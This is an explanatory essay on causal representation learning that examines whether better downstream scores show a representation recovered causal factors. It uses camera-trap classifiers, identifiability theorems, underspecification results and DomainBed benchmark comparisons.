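# Do downstream gains show that a learned representation captured causal factors?

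## What does it mean for a learned representation to capture causal factors?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the variables that produced raw data, such as images, video or text, and the causal relations among those variables. Real datasets rarely record these variables, so researchers often judge a method indirectly, by whether the representation it learns improves classification, transfer to new settings or reasoning. What such an improvement shows depends on the meaning of "capturing causal factors", a phrase people use in at least three ways.

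Ecologists, for example, monitor wildlife with large numbers of camera traps, which are outdoor cameras fixed in one spot that take a photograph when they sense heat or movement. Software that names the animal in each photograph has two parts. An encoder h computes a vector of numbers, R = h(X), from the pixels X. This vector is the representation. A predictor then names the species from R. Naming the species is the downstream task, meaning a task on which people use and score the representation after the encoder has learned it. The same vector could serve other tasks, such as counting animals or telling day from night.

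In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe causal and ordinary methods with a single formula. Training minimises a task loss plus λΩ, where Ω penalises representations that lack a chosen structure and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary methods omit Ω or use a generic one, such as a penalty that favours vectors with many zeros. In a causal method, Ω encodes a condition that the true causal variables should satisfy, for example that variables unaffected by an intervention have the same values in the images before and after it.

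### How the factors produce the image

A structural causal model states how the data came about. It gives each variable an assignment, Z_j := m_j(parents of Z_j, U_j). The parents are the variable's direct causes, m_j is the mechanism that combines them, and the noise term U_j, independent of the other noise terms, stands for everything the model omits. A toy model of a camera trap could have five variables:

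- site: L := U_L
- species: S := m_S(L, U_S), because different animals live at different sites
- the animal's appearance, such as body shape and coat: A := m_A(S, U_A)
- background: B := m_B(L, U_B)
- light: I := U_I

An unknown mixing function g turns these factors into the photograph: X = g(Z). Site and species affect the pixels only through background and appearance. The definition in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) also requires that there be far fewer factors than pixels and that g be injective, meaning that two different settings of the factors never give the same photograph. Real photographs may not meet the last condition, because when a coyote stands behind a bush, many different coats would give the same photograph.

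An intervention sets a variable from outside. As Moran and Aragam (2026) explain in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, the variable's usual causes then no longer affect it, as if the arrows pointing into it had been deleted, while every other mechanism stays the same. Suppose a ranger turns a camera to face a rock wall. Across the whole archive, rock walls may go with coyotes because both are common at certain sites, in which case P(S = coyote | B = rock) would be high. But turning the camera does not change the chance of seeing a coyote, so P(S = coyote | do(B = rock)) = P(S = coyote).

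The learner sees only X, and Moran and Aragam use a linear model to show why X alone is not enough to recover the true factors. Let x = Wz + ε, where z holds independent standard Gaussian factors, W is a matrix of weights and ε is noise. For any rotation matrix P, Wz = (WP)(Pᵀz), and the rotated factors Pᵀz have exactly the same distribution as z. Both versions therefore fit any amount of data equally well, but each rotated coordinate can be a blend of the true factors, such as part coat and part light. A model can thus generate convincing pictures even when the original variables can't be recovered from it.

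Identifiability rules out such blends because it means that, under stated assumptions, the data determine the factors up to harmless changes. In a common version, which Li and colleagues set out, each learned coordinate satisfies R_j = ψ_j(Z_π(j)), where π reorders the factors and ψ_j is an invertible rescaling of a single factor. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) state in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that observational pixel data alone can never yield the causal variables together with their causal model, but they prove that, under mild assumptions, pairs of images from before and after random, unknown interventions are enough.

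### How a feature relates to its label

A variable that generates an image need not be a cause of the image's label. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguish causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, hold that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal.

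The causal relationship between an image and its label depends on how the data were produced. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) describe three ways to produce the data for one digit task. If a writer receives a list of labels and draws them, the label causes the image. If somebody looks at finished images and labels them, the image causes the label. If the writer chooses the digits and records each choice next to the drawing, the choice causes both the image and the label, a situation they call confounded.

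In the toy model, species causes appearance, so a classifier that uses the coat to identify the species predicts anticausally, from effect to cause. If the target were instead whatever a volunteer typed after looking at the picture, the same classifier would predict in the causal direction. Background and species share a cause, the site, and neither influences the other, so the background is a cause of the picture but not of the species. A good classifier should rely on the coat, but the coat is an effect of the species, so a method that kept only "causes of the label" would discard it.

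Selection can also tie a feature to a label. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) describe a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies attract that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score within the dataset. They also prove that if a classifier f would never change its output when only the background B changed, the independence it satisfies depends on the causal direction. In the anticausal case, its output is independent of the background among animals of the same species S (f(X) ⊥ B | S). In the causal direction, with confounding and no selection, its output is independent of the background overall (f(X) ⊥ B). Imposing this second condition on the camera-trap classifier would harm it, because where coyotes favour rocky sites, even a flawless classifier will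 output "coyote" more often in front of rocks.

Machine-learning researchers more often sort features into core and spurious. A core feature is related to the label in the way the task is about, and people expect that relation to hold across settings. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change or reverse elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a boat (core) and the blue background behind it (spurious), and proves that relying on the spurious feature can improve accuracy on new data from the same source.

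A causal graph does not determine which features belong in which group. Veitch and colleagues leave that to the analyst's judgement about the intended use. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes how SpeciesNet, a global species classifier, filters its predictions by the camera's country. This filter is sensible for a routine survey, but it could be a liability for spotting an invasive species in a country it has only just reached.

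Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found very few papers that define spuriousness in causal terms. Most researchers call a correlation spurious if it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, is not one a human would use, or does social harm. A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense without meeting these criteria. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night correlate only because the phase of the moon drives both, but the correlation is stable enough to use for prediction.

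### Recovery, reliance and use

A statement that a representation "captures causal factors" can make any of three claims:

1. Recovery: the representation recovers the factors that generated the input, up to reordering and rescaling.
2. Reliance: the predictor relies on core features and not on spurious ones.
3. Use: the network's own computation uses a particular factor, so that altering the trace of that factor inside the network alters the output.

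Each can hold without the others. An encoder could have perfect recovery, with a separate coordinate for body shape, coat, background and light, and a predictor trained on it with photographs from ten sites would still fail on reliance. Some coyotes look much like dogs, so the background adds information about the species, and ordinary training will give it weight. Another encoder could merge shape and coat into a single "coyote-like" score and discard the background and light. Its predictor could use only core features, so reliance would hold, but nobody could recover the separate factors from that score.

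A classifier can use one factor and not another, so a claim about use must specify the factor. A classifier that identifies bobcats by their spots relies on a core feature but doesn't use body shape, even if body shape is easy to read from its representation. A network that identifies bobcats by the rocks in the background relies on a spurious feature. It uses the background, since its answers change when the trace of the rocks is erased from its representation, and that representation may contain little information about anything besides the scenery.

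Experiments support the distinction between containing information and using it. Researchers commonly test what a representation contains with a probe, a small predictor trained on the frozen vector. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) also removed the information that a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's predictions. It found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the information for its main task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) pairs this method with a complementary test, activation patching, in which researchers copy part of one input's representation into the processing of another and check whether the output changes to match. Later work such as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from this distinction between containing and using information.

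It is hard to establish what a model relies on, even in a well-studied case. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on photographs from ten sites in the American Southwest. It misidentified the animal in 19% of new photographs from those sites and in 41% of photographs from nine sites absent from training. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, attributes the gap largely to the fixed camera's repeated background, which models learn to use. The background is probably part of the cause. But when Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, removing most of the scenery, the errors fell to 8% and 20%, so the rate at new sites was still more than double. They judged the overall mix of species too similar between the two groups of sites to explain the gap. The remaining difference could come from light, viewing angle, camera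 type or scenery still visible in the crops.

Newer and larger models have not closed such gaps. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, which was trained on biological data and can classify more than 800,000 species, on 546 camera traps without training it on those sites. Its accuracy passed 90% at 161 of them and was between 50% and 80% at another 162. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report a steeper fall in accuracy, from 84.77% to 16.17%, when a model adapted to African camera traps was tested on American ones. The two continents also have different species, so the fall is weak evidence of how much the model's success in Africa depended on scenery.

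### Where the problem came from

Schölkopf and colleagues set out causal representation learning as a research programme in a 2021 paper. They observed that most work on causality starts from variables that somebody has already chosen, whereas a camera produces pixels. They therefore made discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations a central problem for the field.

Schölkopf and colleagues argued for causal representations partly on the basis of expected benefits. They assumed that the mechanisms in a causal model are independent, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. For example, altitude influences temperature, and the spread of altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but temperature depends on altitude in nearly the same way in both. A model of temperature given altitude should therefore carry over between the countries, while a model of altitude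 given temperature should not. By the same reasoning, a representation built around causal mechanisms should need few changes in a new setting, so transfer is an obvious thing to test. But they warned that the usual split into training and test data might not suffice for evaluating causal relations, and that the field might need new benchmarks with access to interventions.

Researchers who wanted to show results on real data rarely knew the true causal factors. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *CausalVerse*, which introduced a simulated benchmark with known factors. The true factors are available for toy scenes, such as balls joined by invisible springs, but these scenes are not very realistic. On real datasets, researchers have scored their methods by domain adaptation (fitting a model to a setting with a different data distribution), image classification and visual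 reasoning. Without causal annotations, Chen and colleagues write, it remains unclear whether an improvement comes from genuine causal factors and mechanisms or from "merely task-relevant correlations". Li and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, add that causal researchers judge success mainly by whether the factors are identifiable, while traditional researchers focus on whether the representation is useful.

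A representation can improve a classifier without recovering causal factors or relying on mere correlations. For example, a camera-trap classifier could improve because its encoder combines an animal's shape and coat into a better score for each species. The gain would then come from core features, but the encoder would not have recovered shape and coat as separate factors.

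## Can a task score alone reveal whether the causal factors were learned?

A task score can rank a representation of the background above a representation of the animal. For example, suppose a classifier must tell coyotes from dogs in camera-trap photographs, half of which show each animal. The coat, a core cue, indicates the right animal in 80% of photographs. The background, a spurious cue, indicates the right animal in 90%, because at the training sites coyotes mostly pass in front of rocks and dogs in front of grass. The cues' errors are independent given the label, so a coyote with a misleading coat is as likely as any other coyote to stand in front of rocks.

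A predictor can score 80% with an encoder that exposes only the coat and 90% with one that exposes only the background. With an encoder that exposes both, it can still score only 90%. Both cues are right in 72% of photographs (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 2%. In the remaining 26% they conflict, with the background right in 18% and the coat right in 8%. The best rule follows the background in every conflict, so it scores 72% + 18% = 90%.

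An encoder that ignores the animal therefore scores higher than one that describes its coat. Two encoders also get the same score even though only one of them represents the coat. The scores don't depend on which cue is core. If the coat predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the background 80%, the three scores would be the same, with the coat and background swapped.

A finer score helps only a little. Log loss depends on the probabilities a classifier assigns as well as its final answer, and lower values are better. It is about 0.33 for the background alone and 0.25 for both cues, and the drop reflects the information the coat adds. But a second spurious cue that was right 80% of the time, such as the hour of the day, would produce the same improvement.

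### The same encoders in new domains

A domain is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one group of camera sites. Suppose researchers apply the three trained classifiers to new domains without any retraining. The coat still indicates the correct label 80% of the time, but the background's reliability changes.

| Cue that the encoder exposes | Training domain | New domain | New domain |
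|---|---|---|---|
| Coat only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Background only | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Both | 90% | 85% | 10% |

In the domain where the background predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, the background encoder leads by five points, and its developers could truthfully report that their gain carried over to unseen sites. The encoder loses its lead only when the background is correct less than 80% of the time, and many real benchmarks may not contain a shift that large. It fails badly in the domain where the background is correct 10% of the time, because most coyotes there stand in front of grass.

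The encoder that exposes both cues also scores 10%, because the predictor learned to follow the background when the two cues disagree. The coat is still in the representation. If researchers trained a new predictor in a domain where the background matched the label half the time, the encoder with both cues would reach 80%, while the background-only encoder would score 50%. Retraining in the 10% domain, however, would hide the background-only encoder's failure, because the new predictor would learn to label grass as "coyote" and score 90%. A score in a new domain is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report which parts they retrained there.

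### Different representations with the same score

Some differences between representations do not affect task scores in any domain. Suppose one encoder outputs R and another outputs R′ = φ(R), where φ is an invertible function. For any predictor p that works on R, a predictor that undoes φ and then applies p gives identical answers from R′. The best achievable accuracy is therefore the same for both encoders on every task, as long as the predictor is flexible enough to undo φ.

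A rotation like the one in Moran and Aragam's linear model shows what this can conceal. Let z₁ be the darkness of the coat and z₂ the dimness of the light, and let both be independent standard Gaussian variables. Encoder A outputs (z₁, z₂). Encoder B outputs

r₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and r₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

As in that model, the blended coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to decide whether the coat is darker than average, that is, whether z₁ is positive. Since r₁ + r₂ = √2 z₁, a predictor that uses the sign of the sum of B's coordinates gives the same answers as one that uses the sign of z₁ from A.

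Yet only A has separated the factors. If the light dims and the coat stays the same, both of B's coordinates change. Researchers often measure recovery with the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each true factor with one learned coordinate so that the average correlation is as high as possible, and reports that average. A scores 1 and B scores 0.71.

A less flexible predictor does distinguish A and B, but for a reason that has little to do with causality. Suppose the predictor can only compare one coordinate with a threshold. On the coat task, it scores 100% with A and 75% with B. But if the task is to say whether the picture is dark overall, so that the label depends on z₁ + z₂, it scores 75% with A and 100% with B. The restricted predictor scores higher when one of the coordinates matches the task, and a task may well depend on a blend of factors.

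### The impossibility theorem

Gaussian factors are a special case, because rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is much more general. A disentangled representation, in their usage, is one in which a change to a single underlying factor changes a single coordinate. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose joint density is a product, p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). It states that infinitely many invertible functions f have both of these properties:

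- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z: ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

The proof reduces the general case to the Gaussian one. It applies each factor's cumulative distribution function to make the factor uniform between 0 and 1, then converts the uniform variables into standard Gaussians. It mixes these Gaussians using a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. Reversing the two conversions then gives the mixed variables the same distributions as the original factors.

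For example, if two uniform factors have the values (0.9, 0.5), they become (1.28, 0) on the Gaussian scale. Encoder B's blend then gives (0.91, 0.91), and converting back gives about (0.82, 0.82). If the first factor drops to 0.5 and the second stays the same, the result is (0.5, 0.5). Changing one factor has changed both coordinates, even though the blended pair is uniformly distributed like the original.

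Suppose an encoder perfectly separates the factors z of a collection of photographs. A different process, with factors f(z), would generate exactly the same collection, but each of the encoder's coordinates would mix all of those factors. No method can determine from the photographs alone which process produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this limit, which no amount of data removes, with supervised learning, where a method as simple as copying the labels of the nearest training examples approaches the best possible accuracy as data accumulate. A model's task score can therefore approach its maximum while the factors remain unidentified.

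The theorem builds on work in independent component analysis, which studies how to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded in one room. Comon showed in 1994 that independent sources can be recovered when the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that they generally cannot be recovered when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues describe their main addition to this work as the explicit construction of completely blended factors.

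They also note that the theorem concerns arbitrary data, and that the processes behind real photographs may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. Some training procedures might naturally learn the true factors instead of a blend of them. But a researcher who relies on this has to argue that the method's inductive biases match the structure of the data, which a high task score does not show.

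Extra observations can also distinguish between representations that are otherwise tied. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, in which the factors are independent given an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or a time index: p(z | u) = ∏ p(zᵢ | u). If the factors' distributions vary enough with u, that variation adds a constraint that a single pool of photographs lacks. The choice of u matters because conditioning on a common effect of two independent factors can make them dependent. In one of the paper's examples with two observed variables, using both leaves the remaining factors entangled, while using only one separates the factors.

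### Many models fit equally well

Even without an exact re-encoding, a training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2020, calling it underspecification.

If the coat in the two-cue example is also right 90% of the time, a classifier that follows the coat and one that follows the background both score 90%, even though they disagree on 18% of the photographs. Ordinary validation gives a researcher no reason to prefer either, so which one they get could depend on something as incidental as the random starting weights. In a domain where the background is right only 10% of the time, the coat classifier would still score 90%, but the background classifier would score 10%.

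Perhaps an accuracy score is simply too coarse, and models that agree on the full probabilities of every label would also agree internally. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this for a family that includes many classifiers and language models. Each model computes a representation f(x) of the input and a vector g(y) for each label, and assigns probabilities by

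p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)).

Earlier work showed that if two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole representation space, then their representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this can fail when the probabilities are only nearly identical.

In their construction, one model places each label's inputs in a cluster near that label's vector. A second model has the same clusters in a different order around the origin. As the label vectors grow longer, both models put nearly all the probability on the same label for each input. The arrangement of the clusters affects only how the small remaining probability is divided among the other labels, which hardly changes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of difference between distributions. When the length of the vectors rose from 3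 to 18, the divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of their representations, on a measure that equals 1 when they are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the similarity of their representations was only 0.55. In one run, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other, between automobiles and horses. This is good evidence that models with similar scores can have different representations. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not close. The representations also had only two dimensions, far fewer than usual. In separate tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem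 may shrink as models grow.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears more directly on causal factors. The researchers used synthetic pictures of 33 kinds of bird, each generated with a known attribute such as crest colour. They trained a teacher network to predict both the kind of bird and the attribute, then trained student networks to imitate the teacher's probabilities for the kinds. Students that minimised the KL divergence matched or exceeded the teacher's accuracy on the kinds, but a linear probe of their representations identified the attribute only slightly more often than chance (about 3% for 33 values).

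Other students imitated the teacher's logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. They were less accurate than the KL students at naming the kind of bird but retained much more of the attribute. One version's probe accuracy was 17 percentage points below the teacher's. Anyone choosing among these students by task score would have picked one that had lost a factor used to generate the pictures, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

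The KL students' representations were so loosely constrained because even a very small KL divergence permits a large difference in logits, and the guarantee of similar representations requires a small difference. If τ is the smallest probability that either of two models gives to any label, the squared distance between their logits is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times their KL divergence. With 100 labels, τ cannot exceed 0.01, so this multiplier is at least about 8,500.

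Even if models agreed with each other, that would not show that they had learned the causal factors. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends guarantees of near-agreement to the internal layers of autoencoders, next-token predictors and supervised classifiers. These guarantees hold only up to rigid transformations such as rotations, so two networks could learn nearly the same representation and both blend the coat with the light.

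### When many classes or tasks pin down the factors

Under stronger conditions, good performance does imply knowledge of the factors. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) derives such a result for supervised classification. The setting is one in which each class has a characteristic direction vₐ in the space of true factors, and the factors of its members cluster around that direction. If the classes are equally common and the clusters have a suitable shape, the log-odds between classes a and b are linear in the true factors:

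log[p(a | z)/p(b | z)] = κ(vₐ − v_b)ᵀz,

where κ says how tight the clusters are. An ordinary classifier's log-odds are linear in its representation, (wₐ − w_b)ᵀh(z), where the w's are its learned class weights and h(z) is its representation written as a function of the true factors. Training to the lowest possible cross-entropy, which is the log loss of the earlier example, forces the two expressions to be equal for every pair of classes. Each pair supplies a linear equation. With enough classes pointing in enough directions, the equations can hold only if h is linear. If representations and factors all have length one, h must be a rotation or a reflection.

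The coyote-and-dog task has two classes, so it gives one equation, which fixes a single combination of the representation's coordinates. Recovering d factors this way takes at least d + 1 classes. A benchmark with hundreds of species could have enough classes, but they must also differ along every factor. If all species appear in the same mix of lighting conditions, no equation involves the lighting.

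The result also assumes a perfectly trained model. Nielsen and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model whose loss is only close to the minimum may not learn the expected representation without further assumptions. A rotation also still blends the factors, so even a perfectly trained classifier could mix the coat with the light.

Learning one representation for many tasks can remove the remaining blend if each task depends on few factors. Lachapelle and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2023, for methods that penalise each task's linear predictor for using many coordinates. Suppose one task depends only on the coat and another only on the light. Each predictor needs one coordinate with encoder A but both with encoder B, so the penalty favours A.

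A's advantage disappears if the tasks don't separate the factors. A and B need the same number of weights when every task depends on both the coat and the light in varying proportions, and B needs fewer when every task depends on their sum. So the proof relies on tasks that each depend on only a few of the true factors and that use different subsets of them. A typical benchmark has one label, or a few chosen for practical reasons, and nobody has checked which factors each label depends on.

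### Performance under many interventions

Other results start from an agent's behaviour, without assumptions about its internal design. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision after observing part of its environment. Its utility depends on the decision and on the environment's state, and its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. Classification fits this description, with the predicted label as the decision and accuracy as the utility.

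The environment changes through local interventions. Each changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force but gets no chance to retrain. The main theorem makes two assumptions:

- The decision does not change any variable that affects the utility.
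- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment, so that no single policy is best everywhere.

Under these assumptions, if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions under all those mixtures are enough to reconstruct the whole causal model of the variables that influence the utility, including both the causal graph and the probabilities.

The proof recovers a probability from the point at which an optimal agent switches its bet. Suppose the agent has to bet on "coyote" or "dog" without seeing the photograph, and a ranger turns the camera to face a rock wall. The next animal is then a coyote with unknown probability p. If the agent bets on "coyote", an observer learns only that p is at least one half. To find p exactly, the proof adds a second intervention, in which the ranger leads a dog in front of the camera. The ranger uses the rock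 wall with probability q and the dog with probability 1 − q, and the agent knows q but not which intervention the ranger chose. A bet on "coyote" wins with probability qp and a bet on "dog" with probability 1 − qp. The agent switches its bet where the two are equal, at q = 1/(2p). If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8.

The observer can repeat the procedure with the camera facing grass. If the agent switches at the same point, the background has no effect on the species. The full proof fixes all but one variable, finds how that variable responds, and works backwards from the direct causes of the utility to their causes.

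Richens and Everitt also allow imperfect agents. When the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments because a few finely balanced ones contain variables that never affect the best decision. An example is a variable that changes only the spread of the utility, not its average.

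This result is strong, but an ordinary benchmark falls far short of its conditions. In the camera-trap test by Beery and colleagues, each new site changed the background, the light and the viewing angle together, and nobody varied these factors separately or mixed the changes in known proportions. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. Their proofs also exclude tasks in which the decision alters the environment, but a later result, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the conclusion to such tasks.

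A robust agent in the theorem's sense is also different from what most people would call a robust classifier. In the two-cue example, the classifier that uses only the coat scores 80% in every domain. This is ten points below the best rule in the training domain, and also ten points below the best rule where the background is right 10% of the time, because an agent that knew about the reversal would read grass as "coyote" and score 90%. To have low regret in every domain, an agent must know how the background relates to the species in each one. The theorem therefore supports a claim of recovery, that the agent has learned the causal model, but not a claim that it relies only on core features.

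Richens and Everitt also apply their result to transfer between domains. Suppose the training data give the joint distribution of features and labels but no information about the target domains. An algorithm could guarantee low regret under every shift in the features or the labels only if the training data were enough to determine whether the labels cause the features or the reverse. This cannot be determined from the joint distribution without extra assumptions. If someone claims that a method is this robust after ordinary training, either the method gets its causal information from an assumption or the claim is false.

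### Performance on many goals

Another way to test an agent broadly is to keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act over many steps in a finite environment whose state they can fully observe. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every such goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate.

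They prove that the agent's choices then determine the environment's transition probabilities, P(next state | state, action), with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 when n = 2, which is too large to be useful. It falls to 0.11 when n = 51 and to 0.01 when n = 5,001. For rare events, the bound is larger relative to P. If P = 0.01 and n = 51, the bound is 0.02, twice the probability.

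The proof again uses the agent's choice between alternatives. For example, one could give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways: by trying an action many times, say n, and getting a certain outcome at most r times, or by getting it more than r times. A competent agent chooses the likelier alternative, so one can estimate how often the outcome occurs from the value of r at which the agent's choice changes. This takes only n such goals, so a short list of tasks could be enough if they were designed for this purpose.

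Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem does not extend to goals that concern only the immediate result of an agent's next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is perfect at such goals need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities. If it chooses the action most likely to open a door, we can infer that the alternatives are no better, but the chance of success could be 2% or 98%. Most classification benchmarks resemble this case, because the model gives one answer and is scored immediately, so the theorem would not apply even to a model with a perfect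 score.

An agent can succeed at long goals without learning every causal relation in its environment. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within the same time step. The agent can plan perfectly if it knows the probabilities with which each action changes the pair, but almost any such probabilities are also compatible with Y influencing X. Adapting to interventions on X or Y would require knowing the direction, so Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new domains requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Their theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state, whereas an image encoder receives only pixels. They leave open what an agent would have to learn about variables it cannot observe.

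## Did the causal part of the method produce the gain?

Suppose a research group trains a camera-trap classifier with a new causal method, and it scores 72.5% at unseen sites, where an older classifier scored 60%. The gain can be evidence about causal factors only if the causal part of the method produced it, and new methods often differ from older ones in other ways too. In Li and colleagues' formula, training minimises a task loss plus λΩ, where Ω is the causal penalty. The effect of the penalty is the difference in results between training with it and training with λ = 0, with everything else unchanged.

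### Other sources of a gain

The usual rivals, and the ways to hold them fixed, are:

- Architecture. Larger networks tend to do better in new domains, so both methods should use the same one.
- Pretraining data. Most image encoders start from weights that somebody has already trained on a large collection of pictures. Both methods should start from the same weights, and the collection should not resemble the test domain.
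- Augmentation, which means randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring the training images. Recolouring alone can teach a classifier to ignore green backgrounds, so both methods should get the same alterations.
- Tuning budget. Hyperparameters are settings, such as λ, that training does not learn. Both methods should get the same number of trials.
- Random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers should train each method several times and compare averages.
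- Choice of the final model. The rule for choosing it should use only the training domains.
- Extra labels. If the causal method uses site labels, the baseline should have them too.

Choosing the final model by its test score can produce an apparent gain by chance alone. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and chance makes their test scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will then score about 1.9 points above the average.

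### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalisation, which means training on several domains and predicting well in one not seen in training. They had tested these algorithms with different networks, datasets and model-selection rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that compares algorithms under equal conditions.

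Its first release had nine algorithms. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises the average error on the pooled training data. The others included invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to learn a representation on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain, and CORAL and MMD, which make the distribution of features similar across domains. The seven datasets included the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues and Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label changes with the domain.

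For each algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They ran the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, and trained 45,900 networks in all. They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 models:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.
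- Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains, and retrains on all of them.
- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, but included it to see how much the choice matters.

| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | Best other algorithm, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
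|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. DomainBed's version of ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, including Office-Home (pictures of everyday objects), where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to a larger network, stronger augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They did not test these separately, and they noted that the same improvements might help some of the specialised methods.

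The selection rule often mattered more than the algorithm. On the camera-trap photographs, ERM scored 47.2% with training-domain validation and 52.7% with test-domain validation. This 5.5-point difference is more than twice any algorithm's lead over ERM on those photographs with training-domain validation.

On Colored MNIST, the rule for selecting models can make a causal method appear to succeed. IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points when both used test-domain validation, but the lead disappeared with training-domain validation. A likely reason is that colour predicts the label well in the training domains, so validation there favours models that use colour. IRM can find a better solution, but someone without test data would not know which settings produce it. Comparing IRM chosen on the test domain with ERM chosen on the training domains would inflate the gain to 18.2 points. With test-domain validation,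 IRM has a slightly higher average accuracy than ERM across all seven datasets (69.2% to 68.9%), but this lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six, IRM trails ERM by 1.8 points on average.

### Leakage through pretrained weights

DomainBed became the standard protocol, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that it still leaked information about the test domains. DomainBed's networks for photographs and drawings start from weights trained to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and some test domains consist of similar pictures.

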